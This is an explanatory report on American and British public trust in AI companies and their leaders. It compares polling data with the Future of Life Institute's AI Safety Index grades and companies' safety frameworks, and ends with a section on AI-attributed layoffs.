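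Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies what Americans expect of companies, concluded that the public will more readily trust companies that use AI for "genuine social benefit" and protect people from the greatest risks. It also found that staff training fell from 24.34 hours per employee in 2024 to 21.96 in 2025. Of 110 companies it examined more closely, 39 disclosed a formal AI training program. Training hours matter to people who are afraid of losing their jobs, but they don't measure a laboratory's precautions against a dangerous model.

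Many people may attach no particular meaning to "responsible AI". In *Few People Trust AI*, a survey by the reputation consultancy Caliber, almost half of the Americans questioned were neutral on whether AI companies use technology responsibly. Some of them probably had no opinion, like most people who chose the middle answer in the British experiment.

### What the companies commit to

For companies that build the most advanced models, the main public document on responsible AI is the safety framework. In it, a company says which dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, it will look for in its models, what level of each is too risky, and what it will do if a model reaches that level. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares these frameworks as they stood in early June 2026. A panel of outside experts did the grading for the index, which is published by the Future of Life Institute,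 a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

The panel judged Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy the most detailed framework. It defines risk levels and thresholds, makes a named officer accountable, and provides for outside checks that the company follows its own procedures. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies on an internal Safety Advisory Group, which the company's leaders can overrule. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework now covers manipulation, the use of models inside the company, and misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It is still unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release that its executives want. Meta's framework covers misuse well, but the company doesn't disclose its thresholds, and its board has no power over releases.

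All four companies had pledged to pause on their own if a model came close to certain red lines, and all four have since weakened or dropped that pledge. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. A reasonable argument for this is that a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. The panel objected that if every company reasons this way, none will stop. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

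Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has expressed support. They support this only if several well-funded companies, including some in the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. None has specified what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

These frameworks are mainly about catastrophes. A company could follow its framework fully while its products put thousands of people out of work and its data centers pushed up electricity bills. Another company could eliminate no jobs but release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Most voters would presumably call both companies irresponsible, but only the second would fail a safety framework's standards.

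Companies also change what they count as responsible use. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military applications.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute publishes its Index twice a year. The latest edition, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment covers tests for dangerous abilities, including tests by outsiders before release.
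- Current Harms covers safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks covers the documents described above.
- Existential Safety covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing covers openness about models, risks and incidents, and positions on regulation.

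The institute's staff collected public evidence up to June 3 and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai replied. Seven reviewers then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who coauthored the standard AI textbook; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford; Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth campaign group Encode. The other three, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and David Krueger, are university researchers in machine learning. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains.

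| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Previous grade (winter 2025) | Current Harms | Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | F |
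| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F |

The scores are more informative than the letter grades. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, and the institute gives OpenAI a C+ in one sentence. If a single reviewer had graded OpenAI one step higher throughout, it would probably have kept its old grade. The gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is far larger, too large for a small change in the grading to close.

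Even the leading companies had serious gaps. None had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy.

Of the three concerns voters reportedly focused on in August, the Index covers only misinformation in any depth, through indicators on watermarks and tests for influence operations. None of the 37 indicators is about jobs or utility bills. The institute acknowledges that its Current Harms domain leaves out environmental harm, along with effects on education and the concentration of power.

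### Objections to the Index

The most serious weakness is that the reviewers depend on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify the companies' statements and often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. A company with excellent precautions would get a low grade if it kept them secret, while one that published impressive policies and ignored them might do well unless someone leaked what it was doing.

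A few indicators also reflect cooperation or policy views more than care. Companies get credit on one for answering the institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. xAI didn't return the survey this time and fell from fourth place to seventh. The missing survey probably lowered its score, but the reviewers had much stronger reasons for failing the company, including reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

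The institute picked the reviewers, several of whom are known for their work on extreme risks. A panel of labor economists and data center engineers would have asked different questions. But the emphasis on extreme risks affects the grades more than the ranking. Without the Existential Safety domain, Anthropic would rise to a B- and OpenAI to a C+, but the top four would stay in the same order.

The reviewers could also weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer thought the company was mediocre or that the panel was split between a B and a D.

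eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds a caution for businesses choosing a model, which is that the scores don't certify how safely a given model performs in use. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a rival index that comes closer to doing so. It measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and whether its refusals hold up when people try common tricks. That is much easier to measure than governance, and it also covers much less. A company could top that ranking while its managers punished every employee who raised a concern.

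### The experts' ranking and the public's

Nobody can yet compare the voters' ranking with the experts' because the names and percentages of the eight companies in the August survey are unconfirmed. The two rankings may also have few companies in common. The Index includes only five American companies, while a list of major technology and AI companies could easily include Apple, Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia, which the experts didn't grade. If only two companies appeared in both rankings, their order would match half the time by chance.

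Other polls allow a rough comparison of public trust in Anthropic and OpenAI, which come first and second in the Index. In the Morning Consult figures from Laughlin, Anthropic had the better ratio of trust to distrust, which matches the experts' ranking. Subtracting distrust from trust reverses the order, with OpenAI at +9 and Anthropic at +8.

Anthropic came 15th in another public ranking, the Axios Harris Poll 100, which scores the reputations of the most visible brands in the United States (Axios, 2026). In the same poll, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and by May 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points. Both groups were judging the same conduct, so at least some of this gap must come from their own values and loyalties.

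### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that people who worry about a loss of trust are worrying about the wrong thing. In *How to trust intelligently*, O'Neill (2013) calls more trust "a stupid aim" and says sensible people want to trust those who deserve it and distrust those who don't. Trust is well placed when the other party is reliable, competent and honest in the matter at hand. Her example of too much trust, in a transcript of the talk on the site VoiceTube, is the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff.

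Trustworthiness is a quality of the company, and trust is other people's response to it. O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, insists that people need to judge trustworthiness first. A poll measures only trust, so a company's share in the August survey doesn't show whether it behaves well or badly.

The poll results are weak evidence of how AI companies behave, because most of the people who recorded answers for Slingshot Strategies couldn't tell the companies apart. Patients can judge a surgeon partly by the results they live with, but even someone who uses a chatbot every day can't see how its maker tested it for dangerous abilities.

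Outsiders can check whether a company kept a promise more easily than they can apply those of O'Neill's criteria that require expertise, such as whether it tests its models competently. This makes the weakened pledges to pause among the most useful findings in the Index. A company may have had good reasons to change its pledge, but people who relied on the original now have less reason to trust the next one.

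O'Neill, a philosopher, also doubted that people distrust institutions as much as they tell pollsters. According to Times Higher Education's *Onora O'Neill*, she pointed out in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that people who say they don't trust hospital consultants still want their operations and are cross about delays. AI seems to fit this pattern. Caliber found that more than 40% of respondents used AI tools at least several times a week, but only one in five trusted the content they produce.

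Asking a chatbot for a recipe requires less trust than having surgery, because the person can ignore the answer, while a patient under anesthetic has to rely on the surgeon completely. People may also use AI because their employer expects it. Heavy use is therefore weak evidence that the voters who chose "None of these" secretly trust the companies.

Independent audits might show which companies deserve trust, even if polls can't. The Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* argues that a good audit can reveal who is trustworthy and so give people reasons to grant or refuse their trust. But the Future of Life Institute's expert reviewers found no independent audit at Anthropic and no formal audit at Google DeepMind. The reviewers knew far more than the voters, but they too had to rely largely on the companies' own accounts.

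### A little-known company and a household name

Anthropic comes closest to being a little-known company with strong safety practices. It leads the Index, but fewer than half of the registered voters surveyed by Alvarez and colleagues had heard of it. Such a company could trail a famous rival even if the people who know it think much better of it. Suppose 47% of voters know the company and 20% of them name it as the most responsible, while 96% know the rival and 10% of them name the rival. The rival would still win, by 9.6% to 9.4% of all voters, so the lesser-known company's low share would not be evidence that it is careless.

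Anthropic's 15th place for reputation suggests that many people who do know the company think well of it. But its safety grade, a C+, is mediocre and looks strong only by comparison. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) stresses that the panel also criticized Anthropic's military work. Press reports had linked its technology to an American strike on a girls' school in Iran that killed around 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that even such a use would not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision.

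O'Neill holds that trust should concern particular matters. A voter could reasonably trust Anthropic to test its models for dangerous abilities but distrust its judgment about military customers. Neither an overall grade nor a vote for one company on a list can record both opinions.

Meta is an example of a familiar brand with weak practices. Nearly every voter knows Facebook or Instagram, but the panel gave the company a D+ overall and a D- for current harms. Reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety and Meta's enforcement of an agreement that barred criticism of the company. Still, Meta had published a fuller safety framework and rose from sixth place to fourth.

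Fame could help or hurt Meta in a poll. More voters can name it, but many of them have resented social media for years. If it came near the top in August, the reason would more likely be familiarity than its safety work. A last-place finish would match the experts' view, but perhaps for unrelated reasons. A voter angry about a teenager's screen time has a legitimate complaint, but is hardly judging how Meta would handle a model that could help make a chemical weapon.

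### Do everyday worries compete with severe risks?

Some critics of AI companies think that talk of human extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly fuels hype and investment, for example, which then distract people from present harms. The first step is doubtful because there is a simpler explanation. ChatGPT probably set off the investment, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about existential risk. Even if the talk brought in money, that wouldn't show that anyone had stopped dealing with present harms.

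*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hoes and Gilardi exposed people to stories about existential risk from AI. The participants became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about current harms.

Polls also suggest that the two kinds of worry coexist. *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters see AI as a threat to American workers. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. If the 84% and 73% figures applied to the same population, at least 57% would hold both views. This is only a rough guide,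 because the figures come from separate polls with different questions.

The best polling evidence that concerns compete comes from surveys in which people rank them. Voters in August reportedly focused on jobs, misinformation and utility costs, which suggests that severe risks ranked lower. The Quinnipiac University Poll also found Americans much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. But a ranking always puts something lower down, even for people who are very worried about everything on the list.

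A low rank can also mean either that someone thinks a catastrophe would be terrible but unlikely, or that they think it is likely but exaggerated. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) avoided this ambiguity by asking 120 AI experts and 400 registered voters separately about the likelihood and the impact of 18 scenarios, ranging from economic and environmental harm to existential risk. The same approach in August would have shown whether voters dismiss severe risks or just expect to lose a job first.

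Competition is more plausible among institutions, because legislatures and regulators have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment tested only what individuals worry about, so it doesn't rule this out.

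The experts on the Index panel are also concerned about present harms. One reviewer complained that the companies' focus in testing was "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)", and others cited lawsuits over suicides that families blame on chatbots. In this edition, the institute added two indicators under Current Harms, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use.

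## Other polls on trust in AI companies and their leaders

Americans mostly answer negatively when pollsters ask about "AI companies" as a group or about the people who run them. Several companies get positive ratings when pollsters ask about them one at a time, although many people have no opinion. The August survey's question falls between these two, because co/efficient named eight companies but let voters reject them all with one answer.

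### AI companies as a group

The harshest rating comes from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project that also publishes guidance on political messages. *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that in battleground congressional districts, which either party could win, 23% of people polled in July 2026 viewed AI companies favorably and 65% unfavorably, including 35% very unfavorably.

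AI itself gets much better ratings than AI companies in the same pollster's surveys. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports a national survey from October 1 to 5 in which 46% viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably. A month earlier, the figures were 42% and 51%. Even that earlier gap was only 9 points, compared with 42 points for AI companies. The surveys cover different populations, but battleground districts are politically fairly close to the country as a whole, so most of the difference probably comes from asking about the companies instead of the technology.

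Morning Consult got a milder result with a question closer to the one in August. On May 6, 2026, it asked 1,048 US adults whether they trusted various groups to use AI responsibly. As Laughlin reported, AI companies had a net trust score of −14, meaning the share who trusted them was 14 points smaller than the share who didn't. Large technology companies (−18), news organizations (−22) and the federal government (−28) scored lower. Hospitals and other healthcare providers scored −1, and only the respondents themselves, their families and their friends had positive scores. "None of these" might also have done well if co/efficient had asked which of eight banks or newspapers was the most responsible with AI.

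AI companies scored +11 among people earning at least $100,000 and −22 among those earning less than $50,000. Registered voters tend to be better off than adults in general, so those surveyed in August may have rated the companies slightly higher than a sample of all adults would have.

### The people who run the companies

In August 2026, the broadcaster CNBC published a poll of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, conducted with Generation Lab, a firm that studies young people. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" For each of the nine technology leaders in the poll, most respondents said they didn't trust that person.

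TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) lists the results. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had the trust of 35%, Sam Altman of OpenAI 31%, Elon Musk 30% and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta 29%. Jensen Huang of Nvidia came next, ahead of Sundar Pichai of Google (26%) and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (24%). Peter Thiel (21%) and Alex Karp (19%), both of Palantir, a data analysis company, came last. With a sample of this size, chance could easily explain the order of Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg, but not Nadella's lead over Karp.

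Because respondents rated each leader separately, this poll measures absolute trust better than the August survey, and its result is bad for the industry. The nine trust shares add up to a little over 240%, so the average respondent trusted about 2.4 leaders. However, the share of young Americans who trust nobody on the list could be anywhere from zero to 65%.

The poll also seems to have had no "don't know" answer, since "trust" and "don't trust" add up to exactly 100% for each leader with two published figures. If so, someone who had never heard of Karp would have had to pick one, and "don't trust" is the natural answer about a stranger. "Don't trust" is also weaker than "distrust", and far weaker than the hatred in Wilkins' headline.

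Polls that allow "no opinion" give an idea of how much this could matter. In January 2026, Morning Consult asked 1,801 Americans for their overall opinion of Altman and Zuckerberg. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter control of large technology companies, commissioned the poll. For Altman, 26% of answers were favorable, 30% were unfavorable, and 44% were "no opinion". Of the 1,000 people who had an opinion of him, 467 viewed him favorably.

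If those same 1,801 people had been asked the CNBC question, and everyone with a favorable opinion of Altman had chosen "trust", only about one in nine of those with no opinion would also have had to choose "trust" to reach CNBC's 31%. The comparison is rough, since CNBC's respondents were younger and were asked about AI in particular. But it shows how 69% of respondents can decline to choose "trust" even when favorable and unfavorable opinions of Altman are almost even.

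Thiel is an even clearer case. In a national survey in June 2026, Navigator Research found that 8% viewed Thiel favorably and 23% unfavorably, so about 69% gave neither answer. Two months later, 79% of CNBC's respondents said they didn't trust Thiel. Better-known leaders get bad ratings even when people can decline to answer, so unfamiliarity can't explain those ratings. In the Tech Oversight poll, 33% viewed Zuckerberg favorably and 49% unfavorably, compared with 31% and 52% in a Navigator survey a month earlier. Musk's ratings in July 2025 were 31% favorable and 56% unfavorable.

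Navigator's July poll also included a much more loaded question. In the battleground districts, 65% agreed that the chief executives of AI companies belong to "a corrupt elite" that profits from harmful, addictive products and uses the money to manipulate politics, while 22% preferred a more positive statement. The negative statement combines several accusations, so someone who believed only one might still have chosen it. The question can help a campaign learn which attack works, but it's a poor measure of how many people believe all of the accusations.

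In May, Morning Consult showed adults a list of 16 positive and 16 negative items that included two opposite statements about the leaders of American AI companies. Only 12% agreed that the leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, but only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement. Some may have had mixed feelings, and others may have tired of reading the list.

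Two polls from the fall of 2026 asked about AI leaders as a group. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans on November 13 about the leaders "of major AI companies." Its wording is the most neutral of any question here because it mentions neither harm nor responsibility. The percentages are unconfirmed. In *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, an opinion article in Time, Johnson (2026) wrote that most American voters don't trust AI leaders to make decisions in the best interests of society. The size of that majority and the exact question are unconfirmed.

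Johnson's standard is also demanding, because executives have duties to their shareholders and many voters might doubt that the leaders of any industry put society first. A comparison with other industries would help. In April 2026, Navigator asked Americans to choose up to three industries with too much influence over politics, and 34% chose technology and AI companies. Oil and gas companies came first, with 40%.

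### Companies with positive ratings

Morning Consult's ratings of individual brands are the best evidence that people can distrust the AI industry without distrusting the companies in it. In March and April 2026, more people trusted than distrusted seven of the nine brands with published breakdowns. Google's Gemini led, with 38% who trusted it, 15% who distrusted it and 47% with no opinion. Microsoft Copilot was next, with 37% who trusted it and 16% who distrusted it. Equal shares trusted and distrusted the Chinese company DeepSeek, and only xAI was distrusted by more people than trusted it.

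Within weeks, the same pollster had found a net score of −14 for AI companies as a group among US adults. A difference in population can't explain that contrast, so it must come mainly from the questions. Morning Consult asked about trust in the brands "to do the right thing", which is vague. Someone may trust Gemini to find a reliable recipe and still doubt that Google will limit the harm AI does. A brand name also makes people think of a product, while "AI companies" may remind them of news stories about layoffs and deepfakes.

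People also seem much more ready to judge AI companies as a group than to judge individual ones. About 12% of Navigator's battleground respondents gave no rating of AI companies, but 73% of Morning Consult's had no opinion of Anthropic. The share with no opinion of a given brand is roughly 20 points higher among people who don't use AI than among all adults. A voter in August who knew little about the eight companies might therefore have chosen "None of these" out of a general dislike of the industry.

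Being well known doesn't guarantee a good rating, though. Meta AI and Gemini both had 38% trust, but Meta AI had twice as much distrust, at 30%.

A positive rating can still be poor compared with those of other brands. When Laughlin counted only people who knew each brand, AI had the tenth-highest average distrust of 198 product categories, at 25.5%, slightly above social media and below tobacco (32.2%). Distrust of xAI was 37%, the fifth-highest of about 3,200 brands. Morning Consult sells brand tracking to companies, and its report warns that distrust threatens the AI industry and also invites readers to book a demonstration. That is a reason to read the summary carefully, but the tables also contain plenty of good news for the companies.

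The Axios Harris Poll 100 of May 2026 was even more favorable to Anthropic, ranking it 15th among the most visible American brands, according to Axios. OpenAI came 68th. Anthropic's score differed by only 1 point between Republicans and Democrats, even though the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The ranking shows that Anthropic did better than 85 other brands, but not how many Americans trust it.

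Amodei's low rating in the CNBC poll is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reputation. The lack of a "don't know" option probably explains part of it, since most Americans had no opinion even of the company. The respondents' age may explain some of the rest. CNBC's sample included many members of Generation Z and only the younger millennials, and in Morning Consult's data, Generation Z gave AI brands an average net trust of only +4.1, compared with +17.7 among millennials.

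### Britain and other countries

The distrust extends to Britain. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, from autumn 2026, found that most Britons have negative opinions of AI firms, although tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported that three in five aren't fans.

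Britons also resemble Americans in viewing a familiar product more favorably than the industry. Morning Consult found net trust of +11.2 for ChatGPT in the United Kingdom, compared with +18.0 in the United States. YouGov found that Britons who know ChatGPT rate it above the average AI brand in almost every respect. Trust in ChatGPT varies with age much more in Britain than in the United States. Its net trust was +25.8 among Britons aged 30 to 44 and −6.5 among those over 65.

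Other British polls measure trust in companies that use AI, which include most large employers. In a December 2025 survey, YouGov found that no business sector had a positive net trust score for its use of AI. The consultancy EY found that 43% of British respondents trusted companies that use AI-powered services, according to ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK*. EY advises companies on AI, so it benefits when executives worry about that figure.

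Headlines overstate the evidence from the rest of Europe. In *AI has failed to win people's trust*, Lahiri (2026) wrote for Euronews that surveys on both sides of the Atlantic show distrust of AI and of the executives who promote it. But the only figures on executives come from the CNBC poll of young Americans, and the article doesn't mention the poll's age limit. The European figures are about AI itself, and some are fairly hopeful. In a survey for the European Commission, 55% of EU citizens expected AI to affect daily life positively over the next 20 years, and 35% expected a negative effect. A year earlier, Euronews (2025) reported that 46% of people in five European countries felt positive about businesses using new technology, but the survey question didn't mention AI companies.

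Second-hand reports of the CNBC poll also differ on how many respondents distrust Altman. Gizmodo put the figure at about 75%, while Wilkins gave 69%, which matches TechSpot's figure of 31% who trust him.

Trust is far higher in many poorer countries. ChatGPT's net trust was +80.4 in Nigeria, +72.5 in India and +55.5 in Brazil. The data don't fully support Laughlin's conclusion that distrust among rich countries is almost entirely an English-speaking phenomenon, since Sweden (+10.5) and the Netherlands (+10.0) both scored below the United States. An older survey, which asked whether people trusted AI companies as much as other companies, found the same broad division. Science|Business reported that 35% did in both the United States and the United Kingdom, 34% in France and 68% in India.

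Some of the difference between countries may arise because people in some countries agree with pollsters more readily than people in others, and because online panels in Nigeria and India probably reach mainly educated, urban people. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap of 60 points.

### The polls side by side

The table groups the main polls by topic. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail, and "net" means the positive share minus the negative share.

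| Poll and sponsor | Date | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies as a group** | | | | |
| Navigator Research | July 2026 | People in battleground districts; sample size — | Opinion of AI companies | 23% favorable, 65% unfavorable |
| Morning Consult (Laughlin) | May 6, 2026 | 1,048 US adults | Trust AI companies to use AI responsibly | Net −14 |
| YouGov, Britain | Autumn 2026 | Britons; sample size — | Opinion of AI firms | Most negative |
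| **Each company** | | | | |
| Veleonis and co/efficient | Released August 6, 2026 | 1,566 US registered voters | Responsible AI, eight companies; exact wording — | "None of these" first; percentages — |
| Morning Consult (Laughlin) | March and April 2026 | US adults, 700 to 5,000 a month for each brand | Trust the brand "to do the right thing" | Gemini 38% trust, 15% distrust; OpenAI 32%, 23%; Anthropic 17%, 9% |
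| Axios Harris Poll 100 (Axios) | Released May 2026 | Americans; sample size — | Reputation of the most visible brands | Anthropic 15th, OpenAI 68th |
| **Leaders** | | | | |
| CNBC and Generation Lab (TechSpot) | Released August 2026 | 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 | "Who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" | Trust from 35% (Nadella) to 19% (Karp) |
| Morning Consult for Tech Oversight | January 2026 | 1,801 Americans | Overall opinion of each man | Altman 26% favorable, 30% unfavorable; Zuckerberg 33%, 49% |
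| Morning Consult (Laughlin) | May 6, 2026 | 1,048 US adults | Agreement with statements about AI companies | 12% call leaders credible, 28% call them untrustworthy |
| Navigator Research | July 2026 | People in battleground districts; sample size — | Choice of two statements about AI chief executives | 65% "corrupt elite", 22% more positive |
| Poll in Time (Johnson) | Article of October 21, 2026 | US voters; sample size — | Trust leaders to decide in society's best interests | Most don't |
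| YouGov, United States | November 13, 2026 | Americans; sample size — | "How trustworthy, in general", are leaders of major AI companies | — |

### Whether trust has fallen

Pollsters have asked few questions about AI companies more than once in the same words. Morning Consult's brand tracking is the best recent series. Average net trust in ten AI brands rose from 6.2 when the series began in early 2025 to about 12 that October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026.

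In Morning Consult's polling, net trust fell for seven of the ten brands and rose for three over the year to April 2026. The average change was a loss of 1.4 points. Gemini gained 6 points, while xAI lost 5.5, Perplexity 5.4 and Meta AI 5. OpenAI's 2.2-point loss could be sampling error even if Morning Consult asked 5,000 people about the company in each month compared.

Attitudes toward AI in general have worsened more. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the share of Americans who told Morning Consult that they don't trust AI at all rose from 27% to 36%. Lahiri cites longer-running Pew polling, in which 52% of Americans are now more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Gallup (2026), which runs the Business in Society survey with Bentley University, also found that Americans are less likely than in past years to trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

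However, the trend can depend on the starting year. In Gallup's data, the share who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but it had been 40% in 2023. Navigator's net rating of AI improved from −9 to +1 within a month in the fall of 2026.

The main figures on trust in AI companies before 2025 come from the public relations firm Edelman. Over five years, trust fell from 50% to 35% in the United States and from 61% to 53% worldwide, according to *Public trust in AI is sinking across the board*, a repost of Edelman's 2024 results by Stare Into The Lights My Pretties.

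Half of Americans told Edelman in about 2019 that they trusted AI companies. This seems to conflict with the title of the August press release, which implies that the companies never earned the public's trust. But ChatGPT didn't exist in 2019, and few people could have named a company that mainly made AI, so respondents may have been expressing goodwill toward technology companies in general.

British polls show how a change in the question could look like a change in opinion. In January 2025, YouGov's *How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies* (2025) asked 5,697 adults about companies that create AI models. If its published percentages run in the usual order, about 40% were unfavorable and 30% were neutral. Compared with that 40%, the three in five who disliked AI firms in the autumn of 2026 would represent a large increase. But if the later question had no neutral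 answer, many people who would have chosen it could have answered unfavorably instead, without any change in their opinion.

Partisan differences in trust have changed more clearly than overall trust. In 2024, Edelman found that 38% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans trusted AI companies. By April 2026, Morning Consult's average net trust was 7.4 among Democrats, down from above 12 in October, while Republicans had stayed near 18. The two pollsters asked different questions, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. But OpenAI's ratings in the repeated Axios Harris Poll moved in the same direction, and its reputation is now much better among Republicans. Between the 2024 and 2026 polls, Donald Trump returned to the White House and embraced the industry, which may have reassured Republicans and put off Democrats.

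## Jobs, misinformation, and water and electricity costs

Voters reportedly raised concerns about jobs, misinformation, and water and electricity costs in August, but other polls put jobs well ahead. In a March 2026 survey, the campaign group Climate Power (2026) asked how the rise of AI would affect parts of American life. The number of jobs in the country got a net score of −49, compared with −20 for people's own electric bills and −9 for the drinking water supply. The order was the same among Harris voters and Trump voters.

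A poll can measure how many people expect AI to cause a harm. Researchers need other evidence, such as payroll records or a utility's accounts, to find out whether AI is causing it.

### What people expect to happen to jobs

Seven in ten Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll in March 2026 that AI was likely to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Only 7% expected an increase. Generation Z was the most pessimistic, at 81%. White-collar and blue-collar workers answered almost identically (71% and 73%), although language models mostly do desk work.

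Registered voters feel much the same. In Napolitan News Service's *Voters Split on What AI Means for America* (2025), 77% were concerned that AI would take jobs, up 9 points from June 2023. 49% didn't believe that AI would create more jobs than it eliminates in the long run, 27% did, and 24% weren't sure.

People worry much less about their own jobs. Quinnipiac found that 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. Expecting fewer jobs overall is compatible with expecting to keep your own, because if AI eliminated one job in ten, nine in ten workers would still keep theirs.

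The usual argument for job losses is that AI lets fewer people do the same work. Suppose a firm employs five translators, and AI lets each of them translate 25% more. Four could now do the work of five, so the firm could lay one off, or wait for someone to leave and not replace them. It could also cut its prices, attract more customers and keep all five. The number of jobs lost therefore depends on how much more translation people buy when it gets cheaper, as well as on what AI can do.

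### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). US employers laid off 1.6 million people in September (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). At that rate, companies blame AI for roughly 3 in every 1,000 layoffs.

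Goldman's count could be too low because it leaves out companies that froze hiring, never advertised a job or let a team shrink as people left. It could also be too high because it relies on each company's own explanation, and "because of AI" can mean several things.

When a company attributes job cuts to AI, it may mean that software now does the work, or that the company wants to spend the money on AI instead of salaries. The Irish Times (2026) gives the example of Meta, which cut about 1,000 jobs in its metaverse division in January while moving money into AI devices. AI was a reason for those cuts, but it didn't take over the work.

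AI may have little to do with the layoffs. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the research firm Oxford Economics suspected some companies of presenting ordinary layoffs, such as those that follow over-hiring, as good news for investors. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and employment at the University of Oxford, told the Irish Times that many of the cuts were meant to "impress" investors, and that he had seen no compelling evidence of firms automating a lot of work.

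The monthly figures support this suspicion. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the reasons employers give for announced job cuts. In May 2026, employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts, about 40% of that month's total. The figure fell to 14,029 in June, according to Forkast, and to 1,265 in October. AI did not get worse at office work over those months, so a change in its abilities can't explain the 97% drop. A few very large announcements may have inflated the May figure, or companies may have found that investors no longer rewarded them for citing AI.

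In a Gallup survey from early 2026, also reported by Forkast, only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main cause of their job loss. Workers often don't know why their employer laid them off, so this figure may be too low, while the companies' figures may be too high.

Companies have less reason to impress anyone in a confidential survey. For *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), New York Fed economists asked firms in New York and northern New Jersey how they had responded to AI over the past six months. Among service firms that use AI, 4% had laid people off, up from 1% a year earlier. About 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, 13% had hired more, and just over a third had retrained staff. No manufacturer reported AI layoffs. The survey counts firms, not jobs, so a very large layoff weighs no more than a small one, and it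 covers only one region.

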